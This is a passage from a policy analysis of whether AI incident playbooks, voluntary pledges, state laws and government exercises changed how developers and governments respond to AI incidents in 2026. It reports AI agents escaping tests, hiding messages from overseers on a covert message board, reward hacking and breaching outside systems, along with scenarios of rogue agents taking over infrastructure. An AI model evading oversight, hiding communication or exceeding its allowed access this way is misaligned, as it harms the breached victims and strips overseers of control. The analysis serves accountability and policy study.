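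A checklist helps only if the steps on it are effective. The surgical checklist prompts staff to do things that doctors already had good reason to think worked, such as giving antibiotics on time. Some steps in an AI playbook, such as revoking stolen credentials and preserving logs, have similar support. But there is no well-tested method for others, such as deciding whether a model is safe to restart, and a checklist cannot supply one.

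A reporting scheme also needs to give people a reason to report. NASA gives pilots a receipt that can help them keep their certificates, while CISA's members had to spend effort on a feed that may have given them little useful information. AI developers would want protection when they report candidly, and useful warnings from other companies in return.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

The Ontario study covered 101 hospitals, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. If one developer withdrew from a sharing scheme, the damage could be as bad as when CISA's scheme lost one federal partner. Removing companies' names from reports, as NASA (2021) does, would give such a small group little anonymity. The FAA's five-year condition also suits a pilot better than a company running millions of agents. Such a company could lose its protection after one violation and then have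 little reason to report the next.

Serious AI incidents are also too rare for the kind of statistics that surgeons use. If 12 incidents fell at random across two years, the second year would have four or fewer about one time in five. A drop from eight incidents to four would therefore be weak evidence that a new playbook had worked. The count might also rise after a developer improved its monitoring, because the developer would find incidents it used to miss, a problem hospitals do not have when they count deaths.

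Developers could study more frequent events instead. A company could introduce a new rule for pausing tests to its research teams in random order, as the Norwegian hospitals did with the checklist. It could then time each team's response to alerts. This would test whether staff use the rule under pressure, though not whether the rule prevents serious harm. It would still be better evidence than a count of companies that have adopted a playbook.

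AI failures keep changing, and this difference from other fields is the hardest to get around. Surgeons know most of the ways an operation can go wrong, and bacteria can't learn what is on the checklist and work around it. AI agents can find routes that nobody planned for, such as the message board on OpenAI's package server. Experience helped the security technicians fill the gaps in their playbooks, but nobody has much experience with a new kind of failure. An AI playbook therefore needs instructions for events that match none of its scenarios, including who can stop the work and which specialists to call while the cause is still unknown.

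## Whether toolkits and pledges have changed what AI developers do

There seems to be no well-known controlled study comparing how similar AI developers or teams handle incidents with and without an incident response toolkit. A small or unpublished one may exist, but the public debate relies on indirect evidence, most of it about whether companies adopt documents and keep promises. Very little of the evidence covers how staff use a playbook during an incident.

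| Evidence | What it can show | How well it answers the question |
|---|---|---|
| An experiment with a code of ethics | Whether seeing a document changes the decisions people say they would make | Good design, but a different kind of document and no real decisions |
| Interviews about ethics checklists and reviews of toolkits | Why staff might or might not use them | Useful on obstacles, silent on effects |
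| Audits of pledges and safety frameworks | Whether companies published evidence of keeping their promises | Weak, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without the pledge |
| The dates of developers' reforms in 2026 | Which pressures came before a change and which came after | Fairly good for ruling causes out, weak for proving one |

### Older studies of ethics codes and toolkits

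The closest thing to a controlled trial is *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill, 2018), in which 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers responded to 11 short scenarios, on matters such as whether to report a problem and what data to collect from users. Some participants first saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body. Their answers did not differ significantly from the other participants' answers in any scenario, among either the students or the professionals.

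This is good evidence that circulating a document is not enough to change behaviour. It is weaker evidence about playbooks, which give specific instructions, such as whom to call and which server to disconnect, rather than the principles found in a code of ethics. The participants also only had to say what they would do.

For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners to design a checklist for spotting unfair treatment by AI systems. The practitioners thought it could turn improvised efforts into a formal process and support employees who were already raising concerns. How much it helped would depend on the organisation's culture. The researchers did not test whether anyone's product became fairer, so the study mainly shows what staff want from a checklist.

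In *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2023), Richmond Wong, Michael Madaio and Nick Merrill analysed 27 AI ethics toolkits. Most treated ethics as technical work for individual engineers and gave little help with office politics, such as what to do when a manager disagrees. An incident playbook with the same gap would fail when staff most needed it. When OpenAI's on-call staff investigated the alert of June 2026, they understood much of what the agents were doing but had no rule requiring them to stop the test.

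These studies predate AI agents that could break into another company's systems by themselves, and two of them concern ethics in general or fairness in particular. They are most useful for the obstacles they identify, which have more to do with how companies work than with the technology.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect their model weights, and reward outsiders who found vulnerabilities.

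In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

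The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where 11 of them got zero. The paper gives the average for that area as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. Only the lower figure can be right, because with 11 zeros and no score above 66.7%, the average could not have exceeded 20.8%.

The scores on information sharing matter more for incidents. All 16 companies belonged to an information-sharing forum because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that became CAISI in 2025. But Wang and colleagues found evidence for only seven companies that the forum was used to share information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements giving the institute access to their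 models. CISA's threat-sharing programme had a similar gap between membership and sharing.

A zero in this audit means the researchers found no public evidence, so the scores probably understate what companies did. For example, a company has good reason not to publish how it guards its model weights. Other scoring rules were generous. Companies that made no audio or image models could pass the watermarking indicators without doing anything, and a company got credit for a helpful step even if it also did something that worked against the commitment.

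The bigger difficulty is establishing whether the pledge caused the companies' behaviour. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but Wang and colleagues point out that the market already rewards that. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later, and the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices were closer to the commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, but they are also large companies with plenty of staff to write and publish documents. Separating the pledge's effect from these differences would have required scoring the same companies before July 2023.

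None of the 30 indicators measures whether a company could respond to an incident, so OpenAI's top score is consistent with it having the most serious known breach 18 months later. Anthropic, Google and Meta also scored well and had incidents in 2026. These companies build some of the most capable models, so they had more opportunities for something to go wrong. Still, a high score for keeping pledges did not predict which companies would notice an escaped agent.

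### Safety frameworks and California's law

Since 2023 most leading developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 of these against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices in the others' frameworks would have scored only 52%.

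Two of the most common gaps turned out to matter in 2026. Few frameworks specified when a company would pause development, and few included a systematic way to look for unknown risks, such as the agents' message board. The audit graded only the written frameworks, some of which companies have since rewritten. A company may also be more or less careful than its framework suggests.

California's SB 53 gave developers' published frameworks legal force. Large frontier developers must review their framework every year and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The law also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with the framework. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes similar laws passed in New York and Illinois.

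ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The first prominent accusation came in September 2026, when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, said OpenAI might have broken SB 53 when it released its latest models. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the group complained that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. This is an allegation by a campaigning organisation, and it would take an investigation to establish whether OpenAI broke the law.

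If the allegation is correct, a company legally required to follow its own framework still left out part of it, in the same summer that its agents escaped. Outsiders can notice that a document is missing from a website, but most of an incident response plan consists of steps they cannot see, such as an on-call engineer pausing a test within 30 minutes.

The most detailed recent work on SB 53 is *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting the law into practice, published in November by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. It does not audit who complies. Singer and colleagues describe a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify what the companies claim. They also say that California still has to strengthen its capacity to assess models and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches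 the government. So a year after the law passed, public verification lagged behind the part of the bargain left to companies.

Outside auditors with access to alert logs could check the steps that the Midas Project could not see. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* argues that the state laws prepare the way for AI auditors who would work like accounting firms, investigating whether a company follows its safety protocols and the law.

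### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of controls and audits that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

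1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking, biology and chemistry. Companies should also make sure that their models do not break into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
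4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord carries no legal penalty and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text leaves open the possibility that the measures may one day become law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

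The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future pledges be precise, fit the companies that sign them, and let the public verify compliance. A promise of "an independent outside auditor" is easier to check than a promise to empower safety teams. But the same four layers apply to Anthropic, which trains frontier models, and to Nvidia, which mainly sells chips. The auditor also reports to the company's own board committee, so the public may never learn the findings.

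None of the four layers covers notifying a government or a victim of an incident, so a company could satisfy all of them and still take a month to warn the owner of a hacked website.

There is also little evidence that the accord changed much at the companies with the best-known incidents. OpenAI's technical report, published a month before the accord, already described a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that oversees safety and security, and an internal group that assesses whether safeguards are adequate. METR and Redwood Research had investigated the agents' behaviour. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that before the signing Anthropic had commissioned an outside safety organisation to examine its models' conduct. The accord may still have an effect at a signatory that had no outside auditor before September.

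OpenAI's board committee suggests that a layer of oversight can be in place and still miss a problem. The committee already existed in June, when staff let the test continue. A board committee can act only on what it is told, and at that point even the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board.

### What caused the changes of 2026

Developers did change some of their practices in 2026. The order of events helps to show why.

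| Date | What developers did | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| 20–25 July | OpenAI blocked the hacking test, locked away the research model's weights and stopped training it | OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach |
| 30 July | Anthropic disclosed three incidents from a search of its own records | OpenAI had gone public nine days earlier |
| By 6 August | Meta disclosed a testing incident | OpenAI and Anthropic had both made disclosures |
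| 26 August | OpenAI promised to centralise its incident response | Five weeks of investigation and publicity |
| By 26 September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | Australia's prime minister had announced the Medicare breach |
| 29 September | Six companies signed the White House accord | All of the above |
| 16 October | Federal agencies released the ten key practices | All of the above |

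The accord and the federal practices came too late to have caused the summer's reforms. Timing does not rule out earlier toolkits, because *Deployment Corrections* had been available since 2023 and the cybersecurity guidance for decades. But the reforms came after the breach rather than soon after any of these toolkits was published, so publication was probably not the main cause.

OpenAI's own explanation fits this, since its August report gave the breach as the reason for centralising its protocols. The new protocol for misaligned behaviour is meant to define which behaviours trigger an escalation and how severe each one is, make sure warnings from monitors or employees reach the right people, name the teams that must take part, and settle who may decide to pause work, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart.

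OpenAI is adding this protocol to what it calls its "existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan". The company therefore had some kind of plan before August, though it did not say how old the plan was. If the plan was in place in June, it did not lead staff to stop the test. It apparently had no trigger for agents leaving each other messages, which is to be expected in a plan written before anyone had seen agents do this.

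The plan may have helped later. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By 23 July they reported shutting down all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July staff found another version of the model still running. An unprepared company would probably have been slower, but nobody can say how much of the speed came from the plan and how much from skilled engineers working in an emergency with the company's executives watching.

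OpenAI said that many of its methods for training better-behaved models "were in development well before the incident" and that it was now applying them more broadly. The breach seems to have made the company more willing to put resources into measures it already knew about.

#### Disclosures by rivals

The second explanation is that companies reacted to each other. Anthropic and Meta both disclosed incidents within 16 days of OpenAI's announcement, and neither had announced such incidents before.

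A rival's disclosure gives a company reasons to look for similar incidents of its own. The company knows what to search for, a later discovery by outsiders would be more embarrassing, and admitting an incident is less damaging when another company has already done so. The timing fits this explanation well but does not prove it, since both companies could have been reacting directly to Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July, or could have begun their searches earlier.

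The same thing happened on a smaller scale in Australia. At the 6 October parliamentary hearing where OpenAI apologised, Anthropic said it had reviewed its own transcripts and found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). A company preparing for that hearing would have expected to be asked about such interactions.

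AI companies have increased their searches for model misbehaviour more than their disclosure of it. Mills reported in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. The episodes ranged from failed attempts to get round a safeguard to hijacked websites. Most had caused no known harm, and some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Many were still not public, and the figure of tens of thousands came from unnamed sources.

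#### Law, politics and money

California's law can only have played a small part in the disclosures, because its reporting duty did not cover them. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law's own author regards its narrower scope as a mistake. European law is a more plausible influence. The EU could fine developers of general-purpose models from 2 August, midway through the disclosures, and OpenAI filed a report in Brussels. The White House made its threats in October, after most of the reforms.

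Investors may also have influenced what developers do. Basu describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed his company's share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". Planning to sell shares gives both companies a strong reason to find their own problems before investors' lawyers do, but no published evidence connects this motive with a particular reform.

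The breach and the publicity that followed are the best-supported explanation for the reforms. Both came before the reforms, OpenAI named the breach as the reason, and the reforms address faults that the breach exposed. Toolkits probably influenced the form of the reforms. Severity levels, escalation triggers and named decision-makers are standard in cybersecurity guidance, and a company in a hurry will use what its security staff already know.

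### Australia as a test of OpenAI's reforms

The Medicare breach is a rough test of whether OpenAI's promises changed its conduct. Information Age established that the company's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. OpenAI published its promised reforms on 26 August and emailed Services Australia on 10 September.

The finding came two weeks before OpenAI publicly promised to clarify who decides on "coordinating affected-party notifications where appropriate". The notice came 15 days after that promise, so more than half of the delay fell after it. When the report came out, OpenAI already had a documented case involving an affected party, Services Australia, that it had not yet notified.

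This does not prove that the reforms failed, because OpenAI described the new protocol in the future tense and gave no start date, so the old procedure may still have applied on 10 September. But five weeks of intense attention to incident response, and a public promise to improve it, were not enough to get a short warning sent to a foreign government. The people writing the reforms and the people reviewing old transcripts may not have been talking to each other much, which is the kind of problem the reforms are supposed to solve.

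OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the Australian inquiry on 6 October that the company had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI has since notified Australia about a sixth government site. The time between finding the activity there and reporting it would be a fairer test of those measures than the Medicare case, especially if OpenAI published the date its new protocol took effect.

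On 29 September the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu recounts. An escalation protocol gets warnings to senior people, but if these warnings had already reached them, the protocol would have changed nothing unless it also required them to act. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing a test is more promising because it makes stopping the default.

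### Toolkits as a standard that others enforce

Defenders of toolkits can reasonably argue that a document becomes useful later, even if it rarely changes a company's conduct by itself. A toolkit gives companies, officials and auditors shared terms and describes what a careful developer would do. Legislators, courts and auditors can then hold companies to that standard.

Model cards are the best example of a voluntary template that changed what developers do. *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper by researchers, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a short document with each model describing its intended uses, test results and limits. Leading developers took up the idea and expanded it into long "system cards". SB 53 now requires developers to publish this kind of information, and ZwillGen notes that a model card or system card can satisfy the requirement. Anthropic's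 September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 even reports that the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs on tests that it could not solve without escaping.

Safety frameworks also went from voluntary documents to legal duties in about two years. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law only because OpenAI had already written down what it would publish.

Even without a new statute, courts in negligence cases can treat published voluntary guidance as evidence of what reasonable care involves. Following common industry practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners did not supply radios at the time. A future plaintiff could point to the federal agencies' advice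 to build a mechanism for rapidly stopping an agent, and ask why a developer did not have one.

People also spread a shared vocabulary when they change jobs. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one member of its writing group has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has gone to OpenAI. The company that sends the next report and the office that receives it may well mean the same thing by a "serious incident". These job changes could also make officials too comfortable with the companies they supervise.

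Public scoring can also work indirectly, by helping campaigners. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kogen of an index that ranks technology companies on how well they respect users' rights. Kogen interviewed 11 companies and 14 civil society groups and found that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information. A similar ranking would help anyone who wants to press a developer about its incident response, provided it scored conduct and not just documents.

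This defence has two problems. Companies help to write the standards and can set them to match what they already do, as the September accord largely did for OpenAI. A low standard may protect a company in court, because it can show that it followed the guidance. Enforcement also gives developers a reason to make vague promises, because a plaintiff can measure a company against a promise to notify victims within three days, but not against a promise to notify them "where appropriate".

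The process is also slow. Model cards took about six years to go from a research paper to a California statute, while hidden message boards between agents went from unknown to dangerous in about ten weeks. Law and audits can therefore enforce the parts of a playbook that stay the same from one incident to the next, such as keeping logs, answering alerts and warning victims. OpenAI got these parts wrong in June and September, so enforcing them would be very useful.

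## Whether playbooks and exercises have changed what governments do

A developer's warning helps only if the government that receives it can act on it. The United States is the best test of whether playbooks and exercises improve that ability. By July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, federal officials had two years of outside advice, their own playbook and a list of tasks from the White House, and they had completed two exercises.

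### Early advice to the federal government

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines three hypothetical emergencies. In the first, an AI system escapes its developer's control after the company lets it automate AI research. In the second, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights. In the third, users bypass a released model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. For each, the researchers wrote a plausible scenario, listed how officials could detect and respond to the threat, and looked for gaps. Nobody acted out the scenarios, so the results depend on the researchers' judgement of what agencies would do.

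In the loss-of-control story, some of the company's employees worry about the new system but don't know whom in government to tell. Several of the paper's ten recommendations address this problem by having officials regularly interview developers' staff, place inspectors inside the companies, and run a hotline answered by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. The researchers also recommended a dedicated emergency unit, written plans with triggers, and regular drills. The hotline looks like especially good advice given Australia's slow response to the Medicare breach.

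### CISA's exercises and playbook

In 2024, CISA held two tabletop exercises on AI, in which officials and companies talked through their response to an invented incident. It ran the exercises through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its standing partnership with technology companies and other governments. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* gives the aims as finding opportunities to share information and working out how government and industry should deal with each other during an incident.

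According to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, participants in the June exercise included the FBI, the NSA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir, with observers from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The second exercise, in September, simulated an incident at a financial company.

The exercises led directly to the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which CISA published in January 2025. It is a voluntary guide for companies that build, supply or use AI. A company reporting an incident or vulnerability completes a checklist covering what happened, how staff noticed, which AI systems it affected, what technical traces the attacker left and what the company has done so far. The company also marks how widely CISA may share the information. CISA's staff then analyse the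 report, compare it with other information they have, warn other companies and agencies, and coordinate a joint response if the threat is serious enough.

The playbook suited the events of summer 2026 poorly because it assumes that someone is attacking the AI system. It defines an AI cybersecurity incident as an event that "without lawful authority" endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems it enables or of the information they hold. At NIST's May 2026 workshop, Raunak and Cihon used this definition only for attacks on AI and drafted a separate one for harm from misuse or malfunction. Their examples of malfunction included reward hacking, in which a model cheats on how its task is scored. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do that, so the breach belongs in the category CISA's playbook left out. As a victim, Hugging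 Face could still have used the checklist.

There seems to be no public record of anyone using the playbook in a real AI incident, and the only visible later use is that NIST borrowed the definition. The missing record is weak evidence that nobody used the playbook, since federal law protects what companies share with the Department of Homeland Security from public disclosure. But the best-documented case did not depend on the playbook. Hugging Face reported its breach to law enforcement, and the two companies linked their investigations by talking to each other.

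The exercises do not seem to have helped with the Medicare breach either. OpenAI rehearsed an AI incident in June 2024 with Australian observers present, but in September 2026 it sent its warning to a public inbox in Canberra. The people involved may have changed jobs, and the exercise concerned a different kind of incident. Even so, one of the main reasons to hold an exercise is to build contacts that last until the next emergency.

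### The AI Action Plan's tasks

The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for planning to limit the damage to critical services if AI systems fail. It gave agencies three main tasks on incident response.

| Task | Agencies responsible | Progress before the July 2026 breach |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI into the standards, frameworks and equipment of incident response teams | NIST, including its frontier AI unit | A workshop in May 2026, at which NIST was still "sketching the problem space" |
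| Update CISA's incident and vulnerability playbooks to cover AI | Homeland Security, NIST's unit and the Office of the National Cyber Director | Apparently no published update |
| Set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center | The same agencies | A draft memo in February 2026, with no completion date |

NIST had made the most visible progress, but ten months after the plan came out, its two strands of work were still a proposal. In its workshop slides, NIST was still asking whether AI incidents differed from other incidents and whether existing guidance was sufficient. Those are sensible questions to ask before writing guidance.

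Information sharing and analysis centres are member-run bodies that companies in an industry use to exchange warnings about cyber threats. The AI centre would be the first to cover a technology instead of a sector such as banking, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said in February that the government wanted to get the centre right so that companies would not feel they needed to create a separate group later. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) quotes him calling the project an "ongoing policy dialogue". If the centre had opened by July, it played no visible part in the response.

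Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* found that agencies had made progress on a majority of the plan's 103 recommendations, though even a workshop or a draft memo can count as progress. Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, wrote that the White House's approach to security vulnerabilities had "veered" from the plan.

The government moved much faster on Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where companies and agencies report software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. President Trump established it by executive order on 2 June 2026, while officials were worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos would make cyberattacks far more powerful. By July it was already receiving and ranking vulnerabilities, according to White House (2026). It relied on existing powers and budgets, which probably helped. An alarming new capability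 and a presidential order produced a working channel in less than two months, while the information-sharing centre had taken six months to produce a draft memo.

However, Gold Eagle would have been little help against OpenAI's agents. It handles software weaknesses, but officials facing an escaped agent also need to know who is running it and how to stop it.

### Staff and money

CISA lost many of the people its playbook depends on. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that the agency had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025 and had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left that year. The president's budget proposed cutting up to $707 million and 766 more jobs, although CISA's acting director had told staff that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people.

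An industry source told Axios that the cuts had made it harder for companies to know with whom to share threat intelligence. That is a serious problem for a playbook meant to get companies to share information with CISA. Cybersecurity Dive reported in June that key AI security experts had left, though Andersen, by then the acting director, insisted the agency was ready to play a leading role. Some experts doubted how well CISA protected critical infrastructure even before the cuts, so the cuts may not explain all of its difficulties.

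CISA also seems to have had no plan for an incident of its own. *US cyber agency CISA had to build its incident playbook* (kamal, 2026), a short news item from July, reports that the agency admitted it had "missed" an opportunity to prepare a response plan and wrote one during the incident.

CISA kept publishing with fewer staff. It helped write the federal key practices of October and issued its own guidance on containing intrusions in December. But the number of publications is a poor measure of whether an agency can respond to incidents, because a small team can write guidance over a few weeks, while answering reports requires someone on duty every night.

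The White House also gave the specialist agencies a smaller role. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" when Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in October. In November, experts told Geller that without CISA, the group could stumble in its work with critical infrastructure operators (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). Egan and colleagues had recommended making CAISI, NIST's frontier AI unit, the government's lead on AI risks, but the June executive order left CAISI out, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). A White House spokesperson replied that many agencies were contributing.

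### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, is the most detailed account of how US officials might handle an AI emergency. It describes four runs of a two-hour exercise over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Participants played the cabinet-level members of the National Security Council and had to advise the president.

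Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four groups, and analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the rest. Only one of the 12 people in the third group came from government, while all 11 in the fourth did.

In the first part of the scenario, participants learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second part, set a week later, they learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were now spreading around the world and taking over factories, with no known motive.

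Participants wanted different responses depending on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese military action near Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong attribution could ruin the response.

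Participants therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening critical infrastructure's defences and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. They also wanted to shut down vulnerable machines selectively but doubted that the government could, because officials would need to know where the machines were and get help from the companies, some of them abroad, that made or ran them. Participants in one group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the ordinary phone and internet services needed to organise all this.

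They asked for playbooks on shutting down infrastructure, working with other governments, developing AI defences during an attack, rules for fighting an AI agent, and messages to the public. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared this would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

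### What an exercise can show about real conduct

Exercises are good at showing people that they lack things they assumed they had. RAND's participants discovered that they had no list of systems to disconnect and no reliable way to tell whose agent was attacking. The attribution problem came up in a real attack about a year later, when Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had attacked it but not whose they were.

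It is much harder to learn from an exercise how officials would behave. As in the study of the ACM's code of ethics, participants only had to say what they would do. They weren't risking their careers or a real confrontation with China. RAND's staff also adjusted the scenario slightly between runs and decided afterwards which issues had mattered most, so the findings partly reflect their judgement.

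RAND's exercise also began after the point where several real responses went wrong. Its participants were already assembled and had an expert to brief them. In Australia, the prime minister's office heard about the Medicare breach nine days after OpenAI's email. A useful exercise for testing such delays would start with an ambiguous message to a public inbox on a Friday and measure how long the message took to reach someone who could act.

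RAND plans to give future groups ready-made playbooks to criticise, and to test whether better attribution tools would help. It could also give playbooks to some groups at random and compare their decisions with those of groups without one. This would still be a simulation, but it would provide evidence about playbooks that neither RAND nor CISA has yet produced.

### Which recommendations the government took up

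Another RAND report, by Somani and colleagues in July 2025, covered emergencies in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. They were concerned that governments had no shared way to recognise such an emergency and relied heavily on developers to detect it. They recommended an agreed definition with criteria for detection, safe channels for employees to raise concerns, and regular emergency training at developers, and they asked governments to consider mandatory reporting.

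Egan and colleagues looked more closely at federal capacity and concluded that a handful of companies held most of the technical expertise and that the government was "playing catch-up". They recommended regular exercises with companies and nonprofits, and tests of how well AI developers would handle a national security emergency, similar to the stress tests that regulators give banks.

They also wanted a permanent body to investigate AI incidents, modelled on the Cyber Safety Review Board, in which officials and company experts studied major cyberattacks. After Chinese hackers broke into US government email accounts through Microsoft's cloud in May 2023, the board investigated and reported publicly in April 2024 that Microsoft's "security culture was inadequate". Microsoft had earlier published a mistaken explanation of how the hackers got in.

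The board's members were part-time, it completed only three major investigations, and it could not force companies to provide information. The Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025 and said it would reconstitute the board later. Egan and colleagues proposed a full-time AI board that could issue subpoenas and offer legal protection to companies that cooperate. Such a board could have investigated the Hugging Face breach without negotiating its questions with OpenAI, as METR and Redwood Research had to.

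| Recommendation | Who made it | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A shared definition of losing control of an AI system | Somani and colleagues | Federal agencies defined "control incident" in October |
| A dedicated emergency unit or lead agency | Wasil and colleagues; Egan and colleagues | The White House created its task force in October, without giving the lead to NIST's unit |
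| A staffed hotline or clear reporting channel | Wasil and colleagues | The task force was designing a reporting system |
| A formal plan for specific AI emergencies | Wasil and colleagues | The Future Society found no federal plan for a system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold |
| Regular exercises with companies | Wasil and colleagues; Egan and colleagues | CISA held two in 2024 but seems to have announced no regular series since |
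| An investigation board with subpoena power | Egan and colleagues | Apparently none |
| Renewal of legal protection for companies that share cyber information | Egan and colleagues | Congress had let the 2015 law lapse in 2025, and the law was close to expiring again in November 2026 |

The clearest steps in the table came after the summer's breaches. This timing suggests the recommendations did little to prompt those steps, though officials may have borrowed ideas from the recommendations after deciding to act. Defining an incident and forming a task force are also among the easier items. An investigation board would need staff and a law giving it subpoena power, and companies might resist it.

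### The European Union, Britain and China

The European Union had binding rules before the breach, and its code of practice includes a planning tool that the United States lacks. Developers that sign the code must define risk levels based on what their models can do, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models will reach it. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that this gives authorities time to plan. Under the code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

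Under these rules, the EU AI Office received a report from OpenAI to assess and could demand more information. Australia had no comparable arrangement with OpenAI and found out about its own breach much later. The European case is good evidence that a legal duty gets officials a report. It is much weaker evidence that they can respond to an emergency, because the AI Office's powers are mainly for supervising companies.

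Britain has put more emphasis on people. In 2023 the government committed £100 million to the team that became the AI Security Institute, whose staff test frontier models. In an emergency, ministers would rely on general arrangements, including the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make temporary regulations to deal with a serious threat. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would require essential services and data centres to give notice of a serious cyber incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. That duty would fall mostly on victims, who may not know that an AI agent was involved.

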